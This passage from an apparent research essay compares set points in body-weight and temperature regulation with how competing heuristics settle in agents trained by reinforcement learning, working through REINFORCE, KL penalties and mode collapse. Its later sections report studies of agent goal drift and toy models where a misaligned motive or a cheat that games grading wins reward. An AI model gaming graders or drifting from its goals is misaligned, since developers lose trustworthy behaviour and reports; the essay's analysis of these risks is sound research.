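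Bodies also resist weight gain. In *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*, Lund, Ranea-Robles and colleagues (2024) gave lean mice 50% more energy than they needed through a stomach tube for two weeks. The mice gained about 28% of their body weight and had stopped eating voluntarily by the fifth day. They returned to their old weight within seven days after the tube-feeding ended. Mice that were already obese from a high-fat diet returned to their higher starting weight in six days. In the lean mice, leptin was back to normal three or four days after the overfeeding, well before appetite recovered, so some other signal must have kept them from eating.

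This is hard to reconcile with a purely passive balance, but it fits both a set point and strong feedback on appetite. The obese mice make a fixed set point less plausible, because they returned to a weight that resulted from their diet.

### Two limits instead of one target

In the dual-intervention-point model, the body has a lower and an upper weight limit. It strongly resists going beyond either, but between them it does little or nothing to control weight, which drifts with food, habits and surroundings. Müller and colleagues describe this as two set points with a settling point between them. If the limits were 60 and 85 kg in the worked example, weight could rise from 70 to 77 without any correction, but the body would resist a rise toward 100 once weight reached 85.

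Supporters of the model give an evolutionary reason for it. Very thin animals risk starving, and very fat ones risk being caught by predators. According to the review *Obesity*, these risks roughly balance over a wide range of fatness, and the effects on mortality would have to be unrealistically large for evolution to produce tight control around a single point. Speakman and colleagues suggest that the upper limit began to drift once early humans had weapons, fire and few predators. The limit would now be high in some people and low in others, which could explain why only some become obese where food is plentiful.

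Some physiologists think of a set point as a range. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity*, a recent defence of the set point, describes it as a narrow range in which the body stays healthy. The dual-intervention model differs in that its limits can move independently and may be very far apart.

Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose testing the models by having very thin people and people with obesity fast and then eat again. If everyone defends a set point, both groups should compensate about equally. If there are two limits, the thin people should respond sooner or more strongly, because they are close to the lower one. Some evidence favours two limits. After a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people than in people with obesity. But people with obesity often struggle to lose even 5% of their weight, although they should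 be far above any lower limit.

Such experiments are difficult to run well. In one from 2024, participants choosing from 40 vending-machine foods ate the same amount after a day of fasting as after a day of normal eating. The tempting food seems to have hidden any compensation, so Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues recommend bland food. Nobody knows whether the body regulates weight, fat, lean tissue, stored carbohydrate or something else, and the same fast affects these differently in thin and fat people.

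Overfeeding experiments can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Edinburgh in the 1950s, lean people gained less than people with obesity from a similar surplus, whereas later American and British studies found similar gains. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that 1950s Edinburgh offered less temptation to overeat, so that only its lean residents were near their upper limits. They admit that this is speculative. Unless researchers measure the environment beforehand, they could explain either result by assuming a suitable level of temptation afterwards. In January 2026 their own research centre, Pennington Biomedical, still presented the choice between the models as an open question.

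### Many influences on one meal

The general intake model, which John de Castro and Plunkett published in 2002, comes closer to a balance among competing heuristics. It treats food intake as the sum of many influences, each with its own weight:

I = Σ W_C·C + Σ W_U·U.

The C and U terms both stand for factors that affect eating. The C terms are compensated factors, such as hunger and the contents of the stomach, which also change in response to eating. The U terms are uncompensated factors, such as company at dinner, which don't. The model has no set point for intake or body weight. While the surroundings stay the same, the compensated factors restore the usual weight after a disturbance. When the surroundings change, weight settles at a new level.

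In a computer simulation, de Castro doubled one uncompensated factor. Body weight swung up and down, then settled 7% higher and stayed there as long as nothing else changed. When the factor had a small weighting in the sum, doubling it made little difference. Similarly, in the worked example, doubling an influence that supplies 0.49 of the total drive of 7 raises s to 7.49 and weight to 74.9 kg, a 7% increase. With feedback ten times as strong and a total drive of 70, the same extra 0.49 would raise weight by less than half a kilogram. So how far one influence can shift the balance depends on its own strength and on how strongly the others counteract it.

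The evidence that many small influences shape real meals comes mostly from diaries. de Castro (2010), in *The Control of Food Intake of Free-living Humans*, reports on studies in which people wrote down everything they ate for seven days, along with the circumstances. The size of a meal correlated with several factors, none of which explained much of the variation on its own:

| Factor | Correlation with meal size | Share of variation explained |
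|---|---|---|
| Estimated stomach contents | −0.24 | under 6% |
| Hunger before the meal | 0.30 | 9% |
| Number of people present | 0.30 | 9% |
| Energy per gram of food | 0.33 | over 10% |
| Time of day | 0.20 | 4% |

Meals in company were 44% larger on average than meals alone. The correlation between company and meal size held at breakfast, lunch and dinner, at home and in restaurants, and with or without alcohol, so it doesn't just reflect big restaurant dinners. But it doesn't show that company makes people eat more, since they may invite others when they already plan to eat a lot. People also underreport their energy intake in food diaries, by about 20% on average, though de Castro found much the same correlations in people who underreported and people who didn't.

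The diaries show very little compensation from one meal or day to the next. A large meal isn't reliably followed by a smaller one, and intake on one day explains less than 5% of the variation in intake over the following days. De Castro concludes that physiological regulation plays a very minor role. This may understate its role, because weak daily feedback can still determine where weight settles. In the first version of the worked example, the feedback closes only about a tenth of any gap in a month. An effect that small would barely show up in a seven-day diary, but weight would never settle without it.

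De Castro also studied twins and found that heredity influences the levels of many factors and, for some, how strongly they affect a meal. For example, it seems to influence how much food people prefer to have left in their stomachs when they start to eat. The model assumes such a preferred level for each factor, so it may contain many small targets even though it has none for the body as a whole.

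### Body temperature without a central thermostat

Romanovsky (2007) argues in *Thermoregulation* that even body temperature has no central set point, though Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues use it to explain what a set point for weight would be. The body can shiver, burn a special kind of fat for heat, narrow or widen the blood vessels in the skin, or move somewhere warmer. In Romanovsky's account, each of these responses has its own nerve pathways and starts at its own combination of skin and core temperatures, so no part of the brain has to work out an average temperature and compare it with a target.

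The responses work together because they all affect the same body. When shivering warms the body, the higher temperature can stop one response and start another without any signal passing between them. This usually keeps core temperature within a few tenths of a degree.

The main evidence is that the thresholds for different responses can move separately. When rats go into shock from bacterial toxins, the brain temperature at which they start producing extra heat drops by about 2 °C, while the temperature at which they widen the blood vessels in their tails to lose heat drops by a few tenths of a degree at most. A single lowered set point should have moved both thresholds together. Critics reply that a rat in shock has to keep its blood vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it can't widen them to cool itself. Romanovsky answers that this explains the separation but doesn't refute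 it. The separation also leaves a wide range of temperatures in which neither response is active, much like the range between two intervention points.

When Romanovsky was writing, some physiologists still defended an adjustable set point, and one had proposed a way for neurons to implement it. In 2018, *The thermoregulation system and how it works* presented a "federation of independent thermoeffector loops" as the consensus. Each loop still has its own threshold, which could be called a small set point. Romanovsky prefers to call the resulting body temperature a "balance point", partly so that researchers will stop looking for where the brain stores a target and study the separate loops instead.

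## Where in a trained agent could competing heuristics settle?

Body weight and body temperature can settle because each response changes the body, which alters the next response. If an agent's heuristics settle similarly, their effects must also feed back into them. This might happen within a single decision, over an episode as the agent's actions change its situation, or over training as reward changes the heuristics' strengths. In each case we need to find a level that can rise and fall, a drive that pushes it, and a restoring force.

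### Within a single decision

Suppose a maze agent trained in levels where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, and learned two heuristics. One pushes it toward the cheese with weight w1, and the other pushes it toward the corner with weight w2. This example simplifies a real agent that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Features of the maze help predict whether that agent pursues the cheese or the corner.

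At a junction with two exits, each heuristic adds its weight to the score of the exit it favours. With only two options, softmax makes the probability of taking an exit depend on its lead over the other:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)).

If both heuristics favour the same exit, that exit leads by w1 + w2. If they favour opposite exits, the cheese exit leads by w1 − w2.

| Weights (cheese, corner) | Takes the exit that both favour | Takes the cheese exit when they disagree | The same, with the cheese heuristic half as active |
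|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| (1, 3) | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

These three agents behave the same way in levels like the training ones, because each pair of weights adds up to 4. They differ only when the cheese is somewhere else. The last column shows their behavior when the cheese heuristic is half as active, perhaps because the cheese is far away. Under (3, 1), its bid falls from 3 to 1.5 and the probability of going to the cheese falls from 0.88 to 0.62, although the weights haven't changed.

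Reward from levels where the heuristics agree can't determine the split between them. Under REINFORCE, a rewarded choice of the favoured exit raises each weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that choice. Both weights therefore rise by the same amount, and the difference between them stays what it was before training. If both weights start at zero, they might end at (2, 2), but if the cheese weight starts 2 ahead, they might end at (3, 1).

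The split also depends on how strongly each heuristic responds during training. If the corner heuristic is only half as active as the cheese heuristic, its weight grows half as fast. Starting from zero, the weights would reach 3.2 and 1.6 by the time the total score is 4, and the bids would be 3.2 and 0.8. When the two heuristics disagreed, this agent would go to the cheese 92% of the time, although the corner had predicted reward just as well.

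Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found imbalances of this kind in real networks. They trained maze agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, so both features always indicated the same object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. Shape tended to matter more than colour. When an agent had a second stage of training with a different object, its preferences from the first stage persisted, so the order of training also affected the balance between them.

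Brown and Young describe these choices with the same formula as the junction example. Each object has a score, and the probability of choosing one object over another depends on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. A weighted vote therefore describes the behaviour fairly well, but any mechanism that ranked objects consistently would give a similar result.

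Language models provide more direct evidence of addition. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how a model completes the phrase "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some of its components raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others raise the scores of countries in general, such as "Spain" and "Italy". Many of these components couldn't produce the right answer alone, but their contributions add up to favour "Italy". Some also raise the scores of irrelevant answers, such as "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan comes from. These components retrieve facts, so they don't show that an agent's aims combine in the same way, but they do show that a trained network can add up separate contributions, including unhelpful ones.

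A vote of this kind has a level, the lead of one option over another, which the bids raise or lower. But like the agent with rules about floors and enemies, it has no restoring force. The corner heuristic takes 1 off the cheese exit's lead whether the cheese heuristic bids 3 or 30. In an ordinary feedforward network, later layers can counteract what earlier layers computed, but the signal passes through each layer only once before the agent acts, so it can't circulate repeatedly to bring the opposing influences into balance.

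A single decision therefore isn't a settling point in the strict sense, even though its outcome shifts when any influence changes. The same is true of de Castro's sum of influences on a single meal. Body weight settles only because eating changes some of the influences on later meals.

### Over an episode

The maze agent can have a settling point if its choices affect later bids. Suppose it has a hunger level a, and the cheese heuristic's bid is 3a while the corner heuristic's bid is always 1. The agent makes a long series of choices between cheese and corner. Hunger rises by 0.1 with every choice, and each piece of cheese lowers it by 0.2. The average change in hunger per choice is

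0.1 − 0.2 / (1 + e^(−(3a − 1))).

When a is 2/3, the agent chooses the cheese 73% of the time and hunger falls by about 0.05 per choice. When a is 0, it chooses the cheese 27% of the time and hunger rises by about 0.05. When a is 1/3, it chooses the cheese half the time and hunger stays steady on average. In this example, hunger is the level, its constant rise is the drive, and the growing tendency to eat is the restoring force.

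The number 1/3 is the corner weight divided by the cheese weight, and this agent doesn't store it anywhere. Geary describes a set point as an input to a control system and a settling point as an output.

This feedback also means that the weights determine the agent's long-run hunger rather than how often it eats. In the single decision, halving the cheese heuristic's activation made the agent less likely to choose the cheese. Here, if something permanently halves its response to hunger, the agent eats less at first, gets hungrier, and settles at a hunger level of 2/3, twice the original level. It then chooses the cheese half the time again, because that is how often it must eat to offset the constant rise in hunger.

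Feedback during an episode doesn't always restore a balance. A language model's earlier outputs become part of its input, so if it departs from its instructions once, it can become more likely to do so again. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated how far language model agents drift from their goals. In one experiment, researchers filled an agent's context with examples of it giving meaningless replies, and the agent drifted more when there were more examples.

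*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents are steadier, but not in every condition. Agents instructed to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits held to this goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when their context showed weaker agents drifting from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. Their steadiness under pressure therefore doesn't show that they had a restoring force strong enough to bring them back once they drifted.

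Self-reinforcing feedback can still lead to a steady state if something eventually limits it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of them, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols. One suggested explanation is that each copy slightly amplified the other's positive tendencies.

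Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns, and repeated this with several models and 20 topics. They represented each response as a point in a space of 384 dimensions and subtracted the average for its topic. The debates started in a shared region but moved apart, and each model tended to end in a region of its own. When they reran selected debates, the reruns ended in similar places.

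One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence than it seems. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and treat a result above 1 as evidence of separation. But that distance includes the spread of both sets of endpoints, so the result can't be below 1, and two identical sets would score 2. The diverging paths and repeated runs are better evidence that the models settle in different places.

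When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the endpoints shifted toward the partner's usual region. Claude Haiku shifted its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to shift. This fits a settling point, because a lasting change in one influence, the choice of partner, moves the final state. But runs from the same opening can't show whether a conversation would return to its endpoint after a disturbance. The measured positions also reflect wording and style, which may change even if what a model pursues stays the same.

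A long deliberation can also form a loop, with thoughts in place of moves. Thinking about a doughnut's taste might activate one shard, and the resulting plan to buy it might activate another that favours health. Whether the agent settles on a plan depends on whether each thought strengthens or weakens the opposing shard's bid.

### Over training

During training, the level is the strength of a heuristic and the drive is the push from reward. In the cheese example, this push shrinks as the favoured action becomes more probable. Growth therefore slows, but this is not a balance because nothing pulls the weights back. Similarly, a lake with no outlet would stop rising if the rain stopped.

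Nothing restores the difference between the two weights either, as long as the heuristics agree. If a disturbance raises the cheese heuristic's weight by 1 and lowers the corner heuristic's weight by 1, later rewards will increase both weights equally and preserve the new difference. Levels where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions would push the weights apart or together, depending on which choice earned the reward. When whole strategies compete, an early lead can even grow. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the AI alignment research group Geodesic, the more probable of two equally rewarded options receives the larger update.

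### Many targets, with none for the whole

The lake comparison is strained because an agent can value many things. Body weight and water depth are single numbers, so a force that corrects each when it is too high or too low is enough to hold it steady. An agent's values concern many outcomes, and their strengths can change in many combinations. A force that holds one combination steady may let another drift. Even with two weights, reward in the training levels acts on their sum but not on their difference. An agent's values might therefore be settled in some respects and not in others.

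Pope and Turner compare most shards to a thermostat or bacterium. This creates another difficulty, because a thermostat has a target, unlike the lake's rain and outlet. If the comparison is apt, the baby's settling point would consist partly of small set points, such as having juice within reach.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built an agent along these lines in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. The agent moves around a grid with four resources and has four internal levels. Each level rises when the agent finds the matching resource and otherwise falls slowly. A separate neural network for each level is trained to keep it near a target of 5. At every step, each network scores the four possible moves, and the agent usually takes the move with the highest total score.

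Each network's reward is the reduction in the squared distance between its resource's level and the target of 5. Raising a level from 1 to 1.1 gives a reward of 0.79, raising it from 4 to 4.1 gives 0.19, and raising it from 6 to 6.1 gives −0.21. The networks can therefore learn to push hard for a scarce resource and give way as its level approaches 5. None of them has a target location for the agent, and its path depends on all four levels and on where the resources are.

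Dulberg and colleagues compared this agent with one that had a single network and a single reward combining all four distances. Halfway through the run, they fixed one of the levels at 20, far above any level the agents had encountered. The agent with four networks kept its other levels steady, while the single-network agent's levels were disturbed and didn't clearly recover. Both agents had the same targets, so the result favours separate networks in this setting, but the experiment didn't compare agents with and without set points.

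The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training would produce small set points. The researchers chose the targets and wrote them into the rewards. The networks received the current levels as inputs but not the target value of 5, so each network may have learned to behave as if it had a target without storing one. The agent also kept learning throughout its single run of 30,000 steps, so feedback from its actions and changes from training both helped keep the levels steady.

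The independent temperature loops are a biological example of a system whose parts have targets but which has no overall target. The resulting temperature depends on both the thresholds of the responses and how well they work. As Marino (2026) notes in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, dehydration can reduce sweating, and body temperature then settles at a higher level.

But the temperature loops and Dulberg and colleagues' networks coordinate differently. The loops all affect one temperature, and several can act at once. The networks regulate four separate levels but share one body, which can move in only one direction at a time. So they must compete over every move, as the juice-shard and the company-shard do when the baby chooses where to crawl.

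A shift in many small targets can also look like a change in one central target. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, Imeri (2017) describes once teaching medical students that fever raises the body's set point. Imeri now teaches that illness shifts the thresholds of the separate loops that regulate temperature, and body temperature rises with them. Someone with only the patient's temperature chart couldn't tell which explanation was right. Similarly, a change in many of an agent's shards at once could look from the outside like the replacement of a single goal.

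## Does reinforcement learning bring heuristics to a stable balance?

The maze agent's two heuristics pointed to the same exit in training, so reward raised both weights equally and didn't change the difference between them. But heuristics can also compete. An agent might have two ways of doing a task, be able to use only one at a time, and earn full reward with either. Whether training would bring them to a stable split depends on how each one's score changes as the agent becomes more likely to use it.

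### The push on each score

Suppose an agent chooses among several options. Option i has score h_i and probability p_i, and it earns reward r_i. Under REINFORCE, as before, choosing option i raises h_i by r_i (1 − p_i) and lowers every other score h_j by r_i p_j. Averaged over all the choices the agent might make, the push on h_i is

p_i r_i (1 − p_i) − p_i Σ_{j≠i} p_j r_j = p_i (r_i − R̄),

where R̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j is the average reward. The difference r_i − R̄ is the option's advantage. The probability p_i appears in front because the agent learns about an option only by trying it.

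If three options have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, the average reward is 0.10. The advantages are then 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1, and the pushes are +0.054, +0.036 and −0.090. The first two options are equally good, but the first one's score rises 1.5 times as fast because the agent tries it 1.5 times as often.

### How a small lead grows

Geodesic's 2026 toy models follow this rule, and in them the likelier of two equally rewarded options keeps pulling further ahead. The first proof of this comes from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They follow the quantity v_i = exp(−h_i), which falls as the score rises. With Z standing for the sum of all the exp(h_j), the probability p_i is exp(h_i)/Z, and so

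dv_i/dt = −v_i p_i (r_i − R̄) = −(r_i − R̄)/Z.

The right-hand side is the same for any two options with the same reward, so their v's fall at the same rate and the difference between them never changes.

If we set the starting scores to the logarithms of the starting probabilities, each v starts at 1/p. The first option starts with v = 16.7 and the second with v = 25, a difference of 8.33. Early in training, this difference is smaller than either v. But when the first v has fallen to 1, the second is still 9.33, so the first option is more than nine times as likely as the second.

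| Average reward | First option | Second option | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 60:40 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 69:31 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 82:18 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.08 | 92:8 |
| 99.9% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 97:3 |

The second option's probability rises at first, as both good options become more likely and the bad one less likely. It then falls below its starting value as probability shifts to the first option, even though the second option received full reward every time the agent chose it.

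Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the shares of inferior options fall to zero, but they left open whether the best options might end up with fixed shares. In this example they can't. The pushes always add up to zero, so the total of the three scores stays the same, and the bad option's share can only fall to zero if another option's score rises without limit. The second option's score can't do that, because its v never falls below 8.33. The first option's score must therefore rise without limit, and its share approaches 100%.

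This takes a long time, however, because the pushes on the good options shrink as the average reward approaches 1. At 99% reward, the push on the first option is only a sixth of what it was at the start. In practice, developers stop training before then, so the mix in the finished model depends on when they stopped. Further training wouldn't restore a 92:8 split if the split were disturbed. If someone reset the two options to 50:50, exact updates would keep them there, and a slight nudge towards the second option would make it win eventually.

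Whether the lead grows also depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the original 60:40 ratio would hold under natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. But a 70:30 ratio would hold too, so although this rule removes the force that pushes the options apart, it doesn't supply a restoring force either.

A reward for correctness alone can't bring heuristics to a stable balance, because it doesn't favor any particular split between them. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves that such a reward reaches its maximum however the model divides its probability among the correct answers. Adding a bonus for novelty makes an even division best.

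Real training also estimates the pushes from a limited number of samples, so its updates are partly random. Geodesic simulated twenty runs that started with the two good options exactly equal, and they ended with different mixes. The mixes varied less when each update used more samples and took a smaller step. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, without a penalty like the one described below, sampled updates like these end in a single option with probability 1.

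Reinforcement learning may not restore an option that has become rare. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with three equally correct answers. It used GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers and compares their rewards. Variety disappeared faster when the starting probabilities were more uneven. Once an answer was so rare that the samples seldom included it, it received almost no reinforcement and didn't recover. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.03 appears in only about a fifth of groups of eight.

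Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a positive feedback loop and argue, correctly, that nothing in the ordinary objective can restore balance. But they overstate the speed when they say that ratios between options grow exponentially. The ratio between equally good options grows more slowly as the agent's average reward approaches the maximum.

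### Motives that earn the same reward

Geodesic applied the same mathematics to an agent's reasons for acting, using a toy model in which the agent has three patterns of thought. One usually fails the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but in new situations the "aligned" one still does the task properly while the "misaligned" one does something else. Reward depends only on actions, so the two successful patterns correspond exactly to the first two options in the worked example.

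If the aligned pattern starts at 0.06 and the misaligned one at 0.04, the aligned pattern produces 92% of the successes by the time reward reaches 99%. Swapping the starting values reduces its share to 8%. The average reward rises along the same curve in both cases, so a developer who watched only that curve couldn't tell which agent they were training.

An early lead can matter for a while even when rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time, and a cheat that games the grading always works. Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.09 for the honest method, 0.01 for the cheat and 0.90 for failure. The honest method's score then rises seven times as fast as the cheat's. The honest method keeps its advantage until the average reward nears 0.8. After that the cheat gains, so whether the developer gets an honest agent or a cheating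 one depends on how early training stops.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested how training selects among such patterns in a language model. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts from two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", and Bob did the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels. After this training, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

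They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with the A label only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name the model used. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Training on B questions produced the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model could still answer them, but it no longer took on the character that answered those with the untrained label.

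The effect didn't depend on the characters having names. In another version, the model answered A questions correctly when it reasoned in English and B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese. Training on B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, and its accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

These experiments test what happens when rewards differ, because Bob's refusals on A questions earned nothing. Rewards also differed in a version with twenty characters, each of whom answered three of six kinds of question. Training on three kinds selected the one character who answered all three, which suggests how varied training can favour a more general motive.

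The closest case to a tie was an experiment with dates. Three characters refused all questions dated after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the transcripts. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on questions from 2025, which the second and third characters both answered. The second character ended up with 81% of the responses. Even if the third produced all the rest, the second character's lead over it had grown from three to one in the transcripts to more than four to one. This result agrees with the proof, but it is a single comparison from one starting ratio. A better test would give the third character the lead in some runs and see whether it finished ahead.

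There is also evidence that starting dispositions can matter less in a realistic pipeline. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the usual later stages. The two kinds of document led to different behaviour close to the training distribution, but the gap closed further away, where additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect. This is consistent with the toy models, which predict a lasting effect only for motives that earn the same reward, but it suggests that such ties may be less common or less important than the models imply.

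The models also assume that a single pattern produces each response, but in shard theory, shards combine their bids within a decision. Heuristics that favor the same action, as the cheese and corner heuristics did, strengthen together. When heuristics offer alternative ways to succeed, the stronger one increases its lead. In neither arrangement does anything push the heuristics back toward a balance. A trained agent could contain both arrangements, and Geodesic leaves open what happens when several motives act jointly.

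### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers of language models often add one themselves. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. To stop it from drifting into high-scoring nonsense, they kept a copy of the starting model and subtracted a penalty from the reward. If q_i is an option's probability under the starting model, its penalized reward is

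r_i − β ln(p_i / q_i),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An option that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3β. One that has become rarer gains.

At the best policy under this rule, every option must have the same penalized reward. Otherwise, the agent could do better by moving some probability from an option with a lower one to an option with a higher one. Setting them equal gives

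p_i ∝ q_i exp(r_i / β),

a result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. With β = 0.2, each good option's starting probability grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, before we rescale the total to 1. The three options settle at 0.57, 0.38 and 0.06. The agent earns 94% of the maximum reward, and the good options keep their original 60:40 split.

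This balance corrects disturbances. Suppose the probabilities shift to 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. With the penalty, the next push is −0.033 on the first option and +0.032 on the second, which moves both back towards their old shares. Without the penalty, the pushes would be +0.048 and +0.008, and the gap would widen.

The penalty acts much like the proportional control of body weight. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), its effect on the log-odds of a wrong answer is −β times their distance from the starting log-odds, the same form as the correction k(r − x) towards a target weight. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) shows that a single score settles where the push from reward equals β times the score's change from its starting value. As in proportional control, a constant push therefore leaves a constant offset. In the example, the reward difference is 1 and β is 0.2, so the log-odds of a right answer settle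 5 above their starting value of −2.2, at 2.8.

*Rate or Fate?* also considers a narrower penalty, which applies only to changes in the total probabilities of right and wrong answers. It pulls those totals back towards their starting values but doesn't affect how probability is divided among the right answers.

Even the full penalty can take a long time to have much effect. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can reach nearly the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. They construct a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce the best answer. During training, the best answer becomes exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. The penalty starts to pull the model back significantly only after that, and the recovery takes exponentially many steps. So a settling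 point can exist in theory but have little effect on a model whose training ends before the recovery.

How well the penalty preserves variety depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares it with replay, a method that retrains a small language model on correct solutions it has already found. On the PantryPlan task, the starting model scored 0.91 for diversity. With a strong penalty (β = 0.3), the trained model scored 0.931, compared with 0.557 with replay, and was slightly more likely to succeed within eight attempts. On a mathematics task, the same penalty gave a diversity score of only 0.099 and cut success within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% with replay. The formula helps explain this difference, because a penalty can preserve only the variety that the starting policy had, and a strong penalty also preserves that policy's mistakes.

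Training can also stop before the agent settles on a single option, even without a restoring force. Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, object that ordinary updates can keep strengthening an option forever in response to the same kind of reward. Turner proposed comparing each reward with the reward the agent expects from that action. Once the expectation is accurate, the updates stop. If pizza earns 10 and cookies earn 11, ordinary training ends with the agent always choosing cookies. In the simplest setting, Turner's variant starts from equal scores and ends with the agent choosing cookies 73% of the time.

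That 73% comes from adding each reward once to the starting score, which gives the same result as a penalty with β = 1. But 73% isn't a settling point. If someone altered the scores afterwards, the expectations would still be accurate, so the updates would still be zero and the alteration would stay.

Einhorn tried the variant on a small network playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The network kept a mixed strategy, but the results varied between trials and may have been drifting towards equal probabilities. A reader objected that the probability of some options should fall to zero, such as injuring a coworker (reward −10) when the alternative is shelving a box correctly (reward 0.1). With those rewards and equal starting scores, the variant would still choose the injury about once in 24,000 times.

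### Who holds the reference signal?

The starting policy looks like a reference signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that developers usually compute the penalty against a fixed copy of a model. The training program compares the agent's current probabilities with the copy's and uses the difference to correct the agent. By the definitions used for the thermostat, this is a control system with a stored target.

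However, only the trainer uses that target. Once training ends, the developer can delete the reference copy without changing the agent's behavior, whereas a thermostat stops working if its setting is removed. The reference is also a complete set of probabilities and need not describe anything the agent pursues. Nor does the agent settle at the reference. In the worked example, the chance of failure started at 90% and settled at 6% because the reward was strong and the penalty weak. That final level depends on the reward, the penalty's strength and the starting policy, and it isn't stored anywhere. The agent's resulting balance therefore behaves more like a settling point, even though the training process has a set point.

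Ziegler and colleagues added a second, more literal set point. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare, so in some experiments the researchers chose a target distance and adjusted β during training. The error signal was the gap between the actual and target distances as a fraction of the target, limited to 20% either way, and each step changed β by a tenth of that error. They called this a proportional controller, but it works like integral control in that the changes to β accumulate and stop only when the distance reaches its target. The target sets how far the agent may move from its starting policy but doesn't determine which behaviour changes.

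Some developers periodically replace the stored copy with the latest version of the agent. Huang and colleagues show that this avoids the exponential slowdown in their case, because a strong penalty keeps each stage of training short and easy while the effects of the stages accumulate. If each stage reaches its optimum, the probabilities after t stages are proportional to q_i exp(t r_i / β). Two stages with β = 0.2 therefore give the same probabilities as one with β = 0.1, about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.0004.

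The replacement also removes the fixed level. The total probability of success keeps rising from stage to stage. The split between equally good options stays at 60:40 only if nothing disturbs it. If chance moves it to 70:30 just before a replacement, the penalty will pull the split back toward 70:30 from then on. Speakman and colleagues made a similar complaint about a set point for body weight that shifts with circumstances, but here we can read the code and see both the target and the rule that changes it.

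### Diminishing returns

An agent's choices can settle without any stored reference if an option pays less the more the agent uses it. Sinha and colleagues built this into the reward by dividing each option's reward by its current probability. The push on an option's score then becomes

r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k.

For the three options with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the starting pushes are +0.88, +0.92 and −1.80, so the rarer of the two good options now gains faster. The pushes reach zero when each option's probability equals its share of the total reward, here 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the second option's reward fell to 0.5, the first two probabilities would settle at two thirds and one third. Like the lake, this system needs no stored copy of its final level, though the training program must estimate how often each option occurs.

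Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with several equally rewarding regions. Ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region, while the modified version visited all of them. On a two-dimensional grid, the distance between the agent's distribution and one proportional to reward fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

Psychologists found a similar balance in animals long before. According to *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, animals in many experiments follow the matching law of the psychologist Richard Herrnstein. If B₁ and B₂ are the rates at which an animal chooses two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which it gets rewards from them, the law is

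B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

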